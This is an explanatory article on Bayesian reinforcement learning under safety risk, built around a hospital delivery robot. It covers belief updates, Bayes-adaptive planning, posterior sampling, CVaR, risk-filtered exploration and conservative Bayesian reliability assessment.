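# Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Adapting Reward and Policy Parameters under Safety Risk

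## Rewards, policies and beliefs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Bayesian reinforcement learning deals with agents that must act before they know their task well. Such an agent keeps a probability distribution, called its *belief*, over the quantities it does not know. It revises this belief after each observation and uses it to choose the next action.

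A belief distribution is useful wherever a learning agent's mistakes can hurt somebody. The agent may be pursuing the wrong objective, or its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, may fail in untested circumstances. A belief gives the agent a basis for slowing down, asking a person, or accepting a change to its reward or policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), the field's standard survey, adds that non-Bayesian methods for handling errors in an agent's model tended to be either very conservative or computationally infeasible.

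Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea, though not the name, to Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control", in which a controller has to steer a system and learn its properties with the same actions. J. J. Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) covered decision problems with unknown transition probabilities. Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis developed the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the starting point for most later work.

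### The decision problem and its three unknowns

Take a robot that carries medicines and meals through the corridors of a hospital. The usual model of its task is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- *States* $s$ describe the situation: where the robot is, what it carries, who is in the corridor.
- *Actions* $a$ are its options, such as moving, waiting or braking.
- *Transition probabilities* $P(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. They depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
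- The *reward* $R(s,a)$ scores each step. For the robot it is the number of deliveries minus $w$ times the number of near-collisions.
- The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads the discount as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and the best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

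$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. If the agent knows all five parts and there are few states, it can solve this equation by repeated substitution, without any learning.

The robot's designers do not know all five parts. They do not know how the building behaves, for instance whether the floor is slippery. They may also be unsure what the reward should be. The weight $w$ is a *reward parameter* that somebody had to choose, and it sets how many deliveries one near-collision is worth. The designers also do not know which top speed works best. Top speed is a *policy parameter*, which determines how the robot acts but not how the result is scored.

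These unknowns require different evidence. The robot can learn how slippery the floor is by driving around. The floor and the reward together then determine the best speed. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) makes this dependence explicit: each candidate model of the world has its own optimal policy, so a distribution over models induces a distribution over optimal policies. If the robot should go slowly on slippery floors and quickly on dry ones, a 53% belief that the floor is slippery is also a 53% belief that the slow setting is right.

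Most work on Bayesian reinforcement learning takes the reward as known, on the grounds that, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put it, designers can set it from their knowledge of the domain. Most papers that allow for unknown rewards treat the reward like the unknown payout of a slot machine, where the agent observes a number after each action and estimates its distribution. This handles a noisy reward, but not a weight $w$ that the designers got wrong. In that case the robot observes the *proxy reward* the designers wrote down, and can learn its average to any precision without getting closer to the reward they meant. Evidence about $w$ has to come from people, through corrections, comparisons or demonstrations.

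### One slip

Suppose the floor is either slippery or dry, and the designers give the slippery case a *prior* probability of 0.1. At the robot's normal speed a slip happens on a trip with probability 0.2 if the floor is slippery and 0.02 if it is dry. The robot makes one trip and slips. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

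$$P(\text{slippery}\,|\,\text{slip})=\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.02}=\frac{0.020}{0.038}\approx0.53$$

Among 1,000 such robots, 100 would be on slippery floors, and 20 of those would slip. The other 900 would be on dry floors, and 18 of those would slip. So 20 of the 38 slips would happen on slippery floors.

The revised distribution is the *posterior*, and it serves as the prior for the next trip. A second slip would raise the probability that the floor is slippery to 0.92. Clean trips lower it slowly, because a clean trip is only slightly more likely on a dry floor (0.98) than on a slippery one (0.8). It takes twelve clean trips in a row to bring the probability from 0.53 back below 0.1.

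Using only two hypotheses is a simplification. If the slip probability could be any number between 0 and 1, the Beta distribution is a convenient prior. Its two parameters behave like counts of past slips and clean trips, so after $x$ slips in $n$ trips, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ becomes $\text{Beta}(\alpha+x,\ \beta+n-x)$. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two outcomes. An agent with a finite number of states can therefore store its belief about the world as a table of counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and update it by adding one to a single entry. These methods assume that the truth is among the hypotheses; if a worn tyre caused the slip, the calculation would still return 0.53 for the floor.

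### Changing a belief and changing an objective

To see what the slip does to the robot's behaviour, some payoffs are needed. Divide the day into slots. In one slot the robot can make one fast delivery or, on average, 0.6 of a slow one. Let each slip at normal speed cause a near-collision, let slow trips never slip, and set $w = 5$. The expected reward per slot is then:

| | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Belief in slippery 0.10 | Belief in slippery 0.53 |
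|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Slow | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The robot does better to drive fast before the slip and slowly after it, because the slip moves its belief past one third, the threshold at which the better speed changes. The reward stays the same ($w = 5$ throughout), so the change of speed comes entirely from this *belief update*.

Suppose instead that the hospital replaces $w = 5$ with $w = 1$. Fast driving then earns 0.98 per slot on a dry floor and 0.80 on a slippery one, so the robot should drive fast whatever it believes about the floor. This is an *objective change*. An observer would see the robot change speed in both cases and might not be able to tell them apart. Further fast trips will tend to correct a false belief caused by a fluke slip on a dry floor, but no amount of driving data will reveal a mistaken choice of $w = 1$, because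 the robot scores the data with that weight.

Replacing a policy likewise requires a rule beyond Bayes' rule. In the simple rule given by Masini and colleagues, the agent samples several policies from its posterior over optimal policies and measures the average distance from them to its current policy and to a new candidate. It adopts the candidate only if the candidate is closer on average. An observation can therefore change the agent's belief without changing its policy.

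### Planning with the belief as part of the state

The table above treats each slot on its own, which can leave the robot stuck with an uncertain belief. With a belief of 0.53, the robot drives slowly. Because it never slips on slow trips, it learns nothing about the floor from them. The belief therefore stays at 0.53, and the robot keeps driving slowly for ever, even though the floor has a 47% chance of being dry. Whether the robot should act to find out depends on how useful the knowledge would be later, and a plan can only account for that if it includes the belief.

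The Bayes-adaptive MDP does this by enlarging the state. Each augmented state, or *hyper-state*, is a pair $(s,b)$ of the physical state and the current belief. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the world, the chance of the next physical state is an average over the posterior:

$$P(s'|s,b,a)=\int b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'|s,a)\,d\theta$$

For the robot after its slip, the averaged chance of slipping on the next fast trip is $0.53\times0.2+0.47\times0.02$, or about 0.115. Once the outcome is in, the next belief $b'$ follows from Bayes' rule with no further randomness. The Bellman equation keeps its form:

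$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big]$$

When the reward depends on an uncertain outcome, as it does with near-collisions, $R$ is also an average over the belief. The important difference from the ordinary equation is the $b'$ on the right, which means an action can be worth taking because of the belief it leads to. A policy that solves the equation is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return given the prior.

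Suppose the robot can also run a braking test in an empty corridor. The test takes a whole slot, earns nothing and shows for certain whether the floor is slippery. The day is finite, so the discount can be 1. With $n$ slots left and a belief of 0.53 that the floor is slippery, driving slowly all day earns $0.6n$. Testing first earns nothing in one slot and about 0.742 on average in each of the others, because with probability 0.47 the floor turns out to be dry and the robot can go fast. With six slots left, testing earns 3.71 and driving slowly earns 3.60. With five left, testing earns 2.97 and driving slowly earns 3.00, so the robot should skip the test and drive slowly to the end of the day.

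Exploration needs no separate curiosity term, because the solution includes it whenever its expected later benefit exceeds the reward it gives up. Before the slip, with the belief at 0.1, the test would need at least 15 remaining slots to beat always driving fast. The true number is higher because fast trips already provide some information without a test. At a belief of 0 or 1, the test is never worth a slot.

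A Bayes-optimal policy performs best on average under the prior, but it may not be the best policy for the actual building. For example, the robot that skips the test with five slots left may spend them crawling over a dry floor. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that such a policy's expected performance can be no better than that of an agent that knew the true model from the start.

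The same construction can be used with goals other than maximising a sum of rewards. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications (2026)* keeps the hyper-states but maximises the probability of satisfying a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events.

### Why nobody solves it exactly

Exact planning is difficult because the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the horizon. If any state can follow any other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable hyper-states at a horizon of $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states. A floor plan with 20 states gives 3.2 million after five steps and about ten trillion after ten. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP in which the hidden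 part of the state is the fixed parameter $\theta$. For the general class, *Belief-State Engine (2026)* notes that exact planning is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one. PSPACE-hard problems are widely thought to have no efficient solution. Some special cases are easier, such as bandits, which have a few actions of unknown payoff and no changing state. The Gittins index solves them exactly and efficiently when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted.

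The approximation that requires the least computation keeps the belief fixed during planning. *EUBRL (2025)* describes this "mean MDP" approach, in which the agent averages its candidate models into one, solves that as an ordinary MDP, acts, updates the belief and repeats. A robot that plans this way never runs the braking test, because its plan accounts for the delivery slot the test uses up but not for the later benefit of what the test would reveal.

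A common repair adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a theorem by Kolter and Ng about bonuses that shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of trials. For any such bonus, there is some MDP in which the agent, with probability above 0.15, stays measurably short of the true optimum for an unbounded number of steps. Kolter and Ng's own algorithm uses such a bonus and still performs close to the Bayes-optimal policy, so an agent can be nearly Bayes-optimal and never find the best policy for its environment.

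#### Tree search

A planner can also keep the full problem but search only the promising part of it. BAMCP, an algorithm by Guez and colleagues, builds a tree of possible futures from the current hyper-state by running many simulations. Each simulation draws one complete model of the world from the posterior and uses it throughout. At each point already in the tree, the algorithm picks the action $a$ that maximises $Q + c\sqrt{\log N/N_a}$, where $Q$ is the action's average return so far, $N$ is the number of visits to that point, $N_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried $a$ there, and $c$ is a constant. The second term steers simulations towards actions tried less often.

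BAMCP saves most of the computation by never applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. Sampling updates the beliefs instead, as the example of the 1,000 robots shows. If 100 of 1,000 simulations draw a slippery floor, about 20 of those and 18 of the remaining 900 will reach the branch where the robot slips. The floor is slippery in 53% of the simulations on that branch, which is the correct posterior probability. Guez and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values, up to a chosen numerical precision, as the number of simulations grows.

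In the BAMCP experiments, the benefit of careful planning varied with the problem. On a navigation task called Grid10, with at most one second of planning per step, BAMCP collected a total reward of 32.7, against 21.8 for the best competitor and about 10 for two others. On a small standard problem called Double-loop, it scored 387.6 and the simple bonus method scored 386. Careful planning helps when information is far away and hard to reach, and many safety problems are more like that than like Double-loop.

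#### Posterior sampling

The most widely used approximation, *posterior sampling*, is simpler. Strens introduced it for MDPs in 2000, extending a bandit method known as Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a single model from its posterior and computes the optimal policy for that model. It follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior with what it observed. While the posterior is wide, the sampled models differ, so the agent tries different policies. Its behaviour varies less between episodes as the posterior narrows.

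Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound on the expected *regret* of posterior sampling. Regret is the total reward the algorithm loses compared with an agent that knew the optimal policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, for episodes of length $\tau$, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ total steps. This bound grows with the square root of time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. However, the expectation is an average over environments drawn from the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning (2026)* points out that the algorithm can still learn poorly in some individual environments, and that later variants add optimism to the sampling to cover them. A bound on the average over possible buildings gives a hospital limited assurance, because its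 own building may be one of the hard cases.

Posterior sampling also cannot deliberately choose actions whose only use is information, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out. In the robot example, each sampled model treats the floor as definitely slippery or definitely dry, so a braking test would waste a slot and the robot will never perform one. With a belief of 0.53 that the floor is slippery, the robot will instead drive fast in 47% of episodes and learn about the floor through near-collisions with people. The method's regret bound permits this because near-collisions enter the bound only through $w$, as lost reward.

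#### Learned approximations

More recent work trains neural networks to update the belief and to plan. The usual setting is meta-reinforcement learning, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes as training across a family of related tasks so that the agent can adapt to a new one from little data. The network's summary of its experience so far serves as the belief. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines such a learned belief with a planner that follows many simulated trajectories at once and keeps the better ones. On a function-optimisation task and a grid world with uncertain rewards, larger planning budgets reduced both the experience and the running time the agent needed on a single graphics processor.

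The drawback is that the prior now depends entirely on the training tasks. A robot trained only in simulated buildings with dry floors has, in effect, a prior near zero for slippery floors, so a few slips in the real corridor will not change its belief much.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

After one slip, the robot's chance of slipping on its next fast trip is 0.115. This figure reflects two kinds of uncertainty. The robot does not know which floor it is on, which is *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that data can reduce. Even if it knew the floor was dry, it would still slip on 2% of its trips. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world itself, and learning cannot remove it. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the belief represents epistemic uncertainty and the transition probabilities represent aleatoric uncertainty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization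 with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief (2026)* models epistemic uncertainty this way for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, by treating the transition dynamics as random variables.

An agent that confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty will explore badly. Murphy describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent that earns a bonus for every surprising observation can end up watching a screen of random static, which stays surprising however long it watches. The bonus rewards both kinds of uncertainty. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, static has no informational value, because watching it does not change the agent's belief about anything that affects later reward.

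A second robot drives on a floor that its designers know causes slips on 11.5% of fast trips. It has the same chance of slipping on its next fast trip as the first robot, and the same expected reward for driving fast, 0.43 per slot. The first robot benefits from spending a slot on the braking test when six or more slots remain, but the second gains nothing from the test. Over 100 fast trips, the second robot can expect eleven or twelve slips, give or take three, while the first can expect either about twenty or about two, depending on a fixed fact it has not yet learned. The average number of slips is the same for both, so an agent that plans only for the average will treat them alike over those 100 trips. Distinguishing them requires a measure of the bad cases, such as the probability of exceeding some number of near-collisions, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average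 outcome within a given worst fraction of cases.

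## How uncertainty about future failure is represented

Suppose the hospital robot has made 100 trips without a near-collision. Dividing failures by trips gives a failure rate of zero, but 100 trips are too few to justify that estimate. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior over the failure rate $X$, the unknown chance that any one trip ends in a near-collision. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating it with the 100 trips gives a Beta(1,101) posterior. Its mean is 1/102, or about 0.0098, and the rate is below 0.029 with probability 95%.

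A designer who starts from Beta(0.1,0.9) instead of the uniform prior gets a mean failure rate of about 0.001 from the same hundred clean trips. The two priors differ most at the low failure rates that matter. Before the first trip, the uniform prior puts 1% of its probability on rates below 0.01, while Beta(0.1,0.9) puts 62% there. The hundred trips are strong evidence against a rate of 0.1, but they hardly distinguish 0.001 from 0.0001, since a robot with either rate would probably have completed them all without failing.

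After $n$ trips without a failure, the two means are $1/(n+2)$ and $0.1/(n+1)$, so the first stays about ten times the second until a failure occurs. A single failure brings the ratio below two. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior when failures are rare, as they are for the systems with the best records.

### One failure rate shared by every trip

The posterior mean is exactly the chance that the next trip fails. For a longer run it misleads. If each of the next 100 trips failed independently with probability 0.0098, the chance of 100 more clean trips would be $(1-0.0098)^{100}$, or about 0.37. The full posterior gives a higher figure:

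$$P(\text{100 more clean trips})=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-X)^{100}\big]=\frac{101}{102}\times\frac{102}{103}\times\dots\times\frac{200}{201}=\frac{101}{201}\approx0.50$$

The product shows where the difference comes from. The next trip is clean with probability 101/102. If it is, the posterior becomes Beta(1,102), so the trip after that is clean with probability 102/103, and so on. Every trip shares the same unknown rate, and each clean trip is therefore evidence about all the later ones. (If a mentor takes over some trips, only the robot's own trips enter the product.)

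Using the full posterior and plugging in its mean both predict an average of 0.98 failures over the 100 trips, but they spread those failures differently. Under the full posterior, all trips share one unknown failure rate, so failures come in clumps, with none if the robot is good and several if it is bad. The chance of five or more near-collisions is 2.9% under the full posterior and 0.3% if the mean is plugged in. Plugging in the mean therefore underestimates the chance of having no failures and greatly underestimates the chance of having many.

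Under the uniform prior, the chance of $m$ more clean trips after $n$ clean ones is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. A robot with $n$ clean trips therefore has only about an even chance of completing another $n$ without a failure, however large $n$ is. It needs 9,899 clean trips before it has a 99% chance of completing 100 more.

### Summaries that a decision rule can use

A rule for stopping the robot or slowing it down usually needs one number from the posterior. Four common choices, after the same 100 clean trips, look like this:

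| Summary of the failure rate | Uniform prior | Beta(0.1,0.9) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |
| 95% upper quantile | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 0.01 | 36% | 2% |
| Average rate in the worst 5% of the belief | 0.039 | 0.012 |

Suppose the hospital's limit is 0.01. Under the uniform prior, the robot narrowly passes if the hospital checks the expected rate but fails if it checks the 95% quantile. Under the other prior, the robot passes both checks, but the average rate over the worst 5% of the belief is still above the limit.

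The expected rate is the right number for calculating the expected loss on the next trip, but it does not reflect how unsure the designers are. A quantile and the exceedance probability both do, and they give equivalent tests, since the 95% quantile is below the limit exactly when the chance of exceeding the limit is below 5%. Neither test depends on how far the bad cases exceed the limit, so a 4% chance that the rate is 0.011 and a 4% chance that it is 0.5 both pass. The measure in the last row is sensitive to that difference. None of the four measures is enough to decide whether to call a person, because that also depends on the losses from a failure and from a call.

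### Averaging the worst cases

The last row of the table is an example of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a return $Z$, where higher is better, let $q_u$ be the $u$-quantile, the value that $Z$ falls below with probability $u$. CVaR at level $\alpha$ averages the quantiles over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

When higher values are worse, as with a failure rate, CVaR averages over the upper tail instead of the lower one. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case.

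Say the robot can take a fast route that returns 10 with probability 0.95 and $-100$ otherwise, or a slow route that always returns 4. The fast route has the higher mean, 4.5. Its worst 10% of cases consist of the 5% in which it loses 100 and another 5% in which it earns 10, so its CVaR at 10% is $-45$. The slow route's CVaR is 4. An agent that maximises the mean therefore takes the fast route, while one that maximises CVaR at 10% takes the slow route. The slow route has the higher CVaR at every level below about 92%, so even slight aversion to bad outcomes is enough to change the choice.

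Ranking the routes by their 10% quantile would not reflect the risk of disaster on the fast route. The disaster has a probability of 5%, so it falls entirely within the worst 10% of outcomes and does not affect the quantile. The fast route's quantile is 10 and the slow route's is 4, so the fast route would rank higher even if the loss were a million.

The 5% in this example could be either kind of uncertainty. A lift on the route may be known to jam at random on one trip in twenty, or the designers may think there is a 5% chance that the route is unusable, in which case every trip on it will lose 100. For a single trip, the distribution of returns is the same in both cases. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) separates them by first computing the average return under each candidate model of the world, then applying CVaR across the belief over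 models. The route with the jamming lift then scores 4.5, since there is one model and its average is known, while the possibly unusable route scores $-45$.

They justify this measure by arguing that in applications such as autonomous driving, the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Where that is false, the measure leaves out a real hazard, and the agent would take the route with the jamming lift and lose 100 on one trip in twenty.

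In small experiments, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested an exponential utility as well as CVaR. For mild risk aversion, this utility amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance across models from the mean. In a grid world, over about 100 runs, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one, with slightly different numbers of falls. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with the mildest aversion setting were overly cautious, while agents with two stronger settings behaved like risk-neutral learners. Stronger aversion should produce more caution, and a likely reason it didn't is noise in the learning algorithm, whose high variance Eriksson and Dimitrakakis acknowledge. Applying CVaR to a whole sequence of actions is even harder, because which futures count as the worst changes as the agent learns.

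### Filtering actions by their believed risk

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses its belief about risk at every step while it is still learning. Two learners share control. One runs Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action from experience, without a model of the world. The other keeps a belief about the world and removes actions that look too dangerous. The agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but does not know how its actions change its state.

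The second learner works as follows.

1. *Count transitions.* It keeps its belief about the world as a Dirichlet table of counts, which gives the expected probability of each transition as well as variances and covariances.
2. *Estimate the expected risk.* The risk of an action is the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps, if the agent takes that action now and afterwards always takes the one it believes safest. The learner works backwards from the unsafe states, which have risk 1, using the expected transition probabilities.
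3. *Estimate the spread.* The risk is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, so uncertainty about them makes the risk itself uncertain. The learner replaces the polynomial by its tangent at the expected probabilities. This gives an approximate variance $\bar V=\nabla g^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla g$, where $g$ is the polynomial and $\Sigma$ holds the covariances from step 1.
4. *Form a confidence bound.* Cantelli's inequality limits how much probability any distribution with a given mean and variance can have far above its mean. With $\bar\varrho$ for the expected risk and $C$ for the required confidence, the true risk is at most $\Phi$ with probability at least $C$, where

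$$\Phi=\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\bar V\,\frac{C}{1-C}}$$

5. *Filter.* The agent may choose only among actions whose $\Phi$ is below a fixed limit, and favours those with the highest estimated reward. If no action passes, it goes into a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

The hospital robot's 100 clean trips illustrate how strict this bound is. Under the uniform prior, the failure rate has mean 0.0098 and standard deviation 0.0097. At 95% confidence, the square root multiplies the standard deviation by 4.36, so $\Phi$ is 0.052. At 90%, the multiplier is 3 and $\Phi$ is 0.039. A limit of 0.05 would therefore forbid the next trip at 95% confidence and allow it at 90%. The exact 95% quantile is only 0.029. The bound is nearly twice that because the inequality has to hold for every shape of distribution.

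#### What happened on the bridge

In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent had five actions and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The risk horizon was two steps. Mitta and colleagues compared three priors: a flat one with a count of 1 for every outcome, a weak one with a count of 12 for the intended move, and a strong one with a count of 96 for that move, which matches the true slip rate. The results are averages over ten runs. Episodes that ended in neither a crossing nor a failure ran out of time.

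| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |
| Flat | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Strong | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

With a sensible combination of prior and limit, the filter removed nearly all the failures and also sped up learning, because an agent that survives can reach the far side of the bridge. With Q-learning, the agent almost never crossed the bridge in its first 500 episodes.

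Oddly, at a limit of 0.01, the strong, accurate prior led to 14.4 failures and the weak, inaccurate one to only 0.5. In the extended version of the paper, Mitta and colleagues trace this to the cells beside the unsafe area, where an agent stepping away from the edge has a 1% chance of slipping over it. The strong prior correctly puts that chance at 1%, while the weak prior puts it at 1 in 16, or 6.25%. The agent with the strong prior therefore walked along the edge, while the weak prior's error happened to keep the other agent a cell away. This success did not carry over even to a small change in the task. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the weak prior with the same limit led to 17.6 crossings and 14.5 failures in 500 episodes.

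The 14.4 failures also amount to 2.9% of episodes. This is well above 1% because the 1% limit applies only to the next two steps, and a crossing takes at least 22. Anyone setting such a limit therefore has to work out the risk it implies for a whole journey.

A strict limit with a flat prior failed for another reason. Near any unsafe cell, the agent judged every action too risky and entered safety mode, where it chose actions at random. If it chose to stay put and nothing bad happened, it then judged staying put the safest action and chose it on every later visit. The hospital robot that drives slowly forever is stuck in the same way.

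Mitta and colleagues also tested a version of the game Pacman with about ten times as many states. To pass a 75% success rate, the agent needed 311 episodes, including 77 failures, with a two-step horizon, and 275 episodes, including 68 failures, with a three-step horizon. Q-learning lost all 1,500 games. Only one agent was tested at each horizon, and the researchers acknowledge that looking further ahead may have helped only by raising every risk estimate, which would have the same effect as lowering the risk limit.

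#### Where the approximation is weak

Step 2 plugs expected probabilities into the risk formula, the same shortcut that turned 0.50 into 0.37 for the robot's next 100 trips. The error is small over two or three steps. For two trips, the plugged-in risk is 0.0195 and the exact risk is 0.0194. The error would no longer be small over long horizons, where the tangent in step 3 also becomes less accurate. Cantelli's inequality holds for the exact mean and variance, so the stated confidence is only approximate when these are approximated.

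Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent tries every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. A working filter prevents this, so the theorem supports the estimates for actions the agent keeps taking but gives little support to the estimates for actions it avoids.

The required confidence $C$ also falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, to let it explore. Because $C$ falls with visits to the state rather than trials of the action, the agent can eventually judge an untried action in a familiar state by expected risk alone, even though it is as uncertain about that action as it was at the start.

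### What a partly specified prior can support

The priors on the bridge came from experimenters who knew the slip rate. In a hospital, designers might be able to use simulations and earlier robots to defend a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001", but they would struggle to defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which originated in software safety, needs only such a statement. It considers every prior consistent with the statement and reports the worst posterior any of them can produce. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied an early case, in which an expert can put a probability on a claim about a system's failure rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applied the method to robots with no recorded catastrophic failure.

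Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the case of a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some target $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean trips, the confidence that the rate is below a looser bound $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The worst-case prior puts probability $\theta$ at $\varepsilon$, where a good robot is least likely to produce a clean record, and the remaining probability just above $p$, where a bad robot is most likely to produce one.

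When $\varepsilon=0.001$, $p=0.01$ and $\theta=0.9$, the robot needs 83 failure-free trips to reach 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.01. If $\theta=0.1$, it needs 569. A classical test, which uses no prior, requires 299. Being conservative about the prior can therefore require less evidence than the classical test, provided the designers have grounds for their 90% prior confidence.

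The bound also shows how much confidence a convenient prior can add without justification. A Beta(0.1,0.9) prior implies a 49% chance that the failure rate is below 0.001, and after 100 clean trips it gives 98% confidence that the rate is below 0.01. The bound, which assumes only the 49% figure, gives 71%. The other 27 percentage points come from the shape of the Beta distribution, which was chosen because it makes the algebra easy.

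For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The target rate, $\varepsilon$, was a hundred times lower. The test required 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence in the target and 476 million with 10%, compared with 275 million for the classical test. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim stricter than the target, because the stated prior belief allows the rate to be exactly $\varepsilon$. Failures also increase the miles required. For a bound about 2.6 times stricter than the human rate, and with one recorded fatality, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles even at 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

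#### The worst prior depends on the question

Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for the expected failure rate differs from the most pessimistic prior for confidence in a bound. They also show that swapping the two gives answers that are too optimistic, so no single pessimistic prior works for both.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examine the chance that software will complete its next $m$ uses without failure. Under a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free uses to support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst case within each range, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free uses, depending on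 where the ranges begin and end.

Some evidence suggests instead that a component may have no faults at all. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo considered an assessor who gives a probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, but doesn't say how likely other rates are. Suppose that probability is 50% and the component has worked 100 times. The chance of 100 more clean uses is then at least 83%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior, and the chance of ten more is at least 97%. The 83% applies in the worst case, where a faulty version fails on about 0.9% of uses, which is rare enough to have survived so far but frequent enough to fail soon. This method could suit the robot's emergency-stop software but not its driving, since no robot on a real floor has a zero chance of slipping. A single failure also reduces the lower bound to zero, because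 it rules out a zero failure rate and the assessor has set no limit on how high the rate might otherwise be.

Bounds on survival suit gradual deployment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe confidence bootstrapping, in which operators restrict use at first and each stage completed without failure tightens the prediction for the next.

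#### What the record leaves out

The same 2026 paper examines a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If it fails once and the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor can calculate how many further failure-free uses would restore 95% confidence. If the log does record the type, there may be no sufficient number. This is because the most sceptical prior allows that a good monitor never fails in that particular way, in which case the observed failure must have come from a bad one. The less detailed log gives a more reassuring result only because it omits the type. The required number becomes finite again if there is evidence that even a good monitor has some small rate of each type of failure.

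All these calculations assume that trips fail independently and at one fixed rate. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper summarises work on correlated failures, which found that small departures from independence can change the conclusions substantially. For a learning agent, the fixed rate is perhaps harder to justify than independence, because the agent's policy keeps changing and its failure-free trips were made under an earlier policy.

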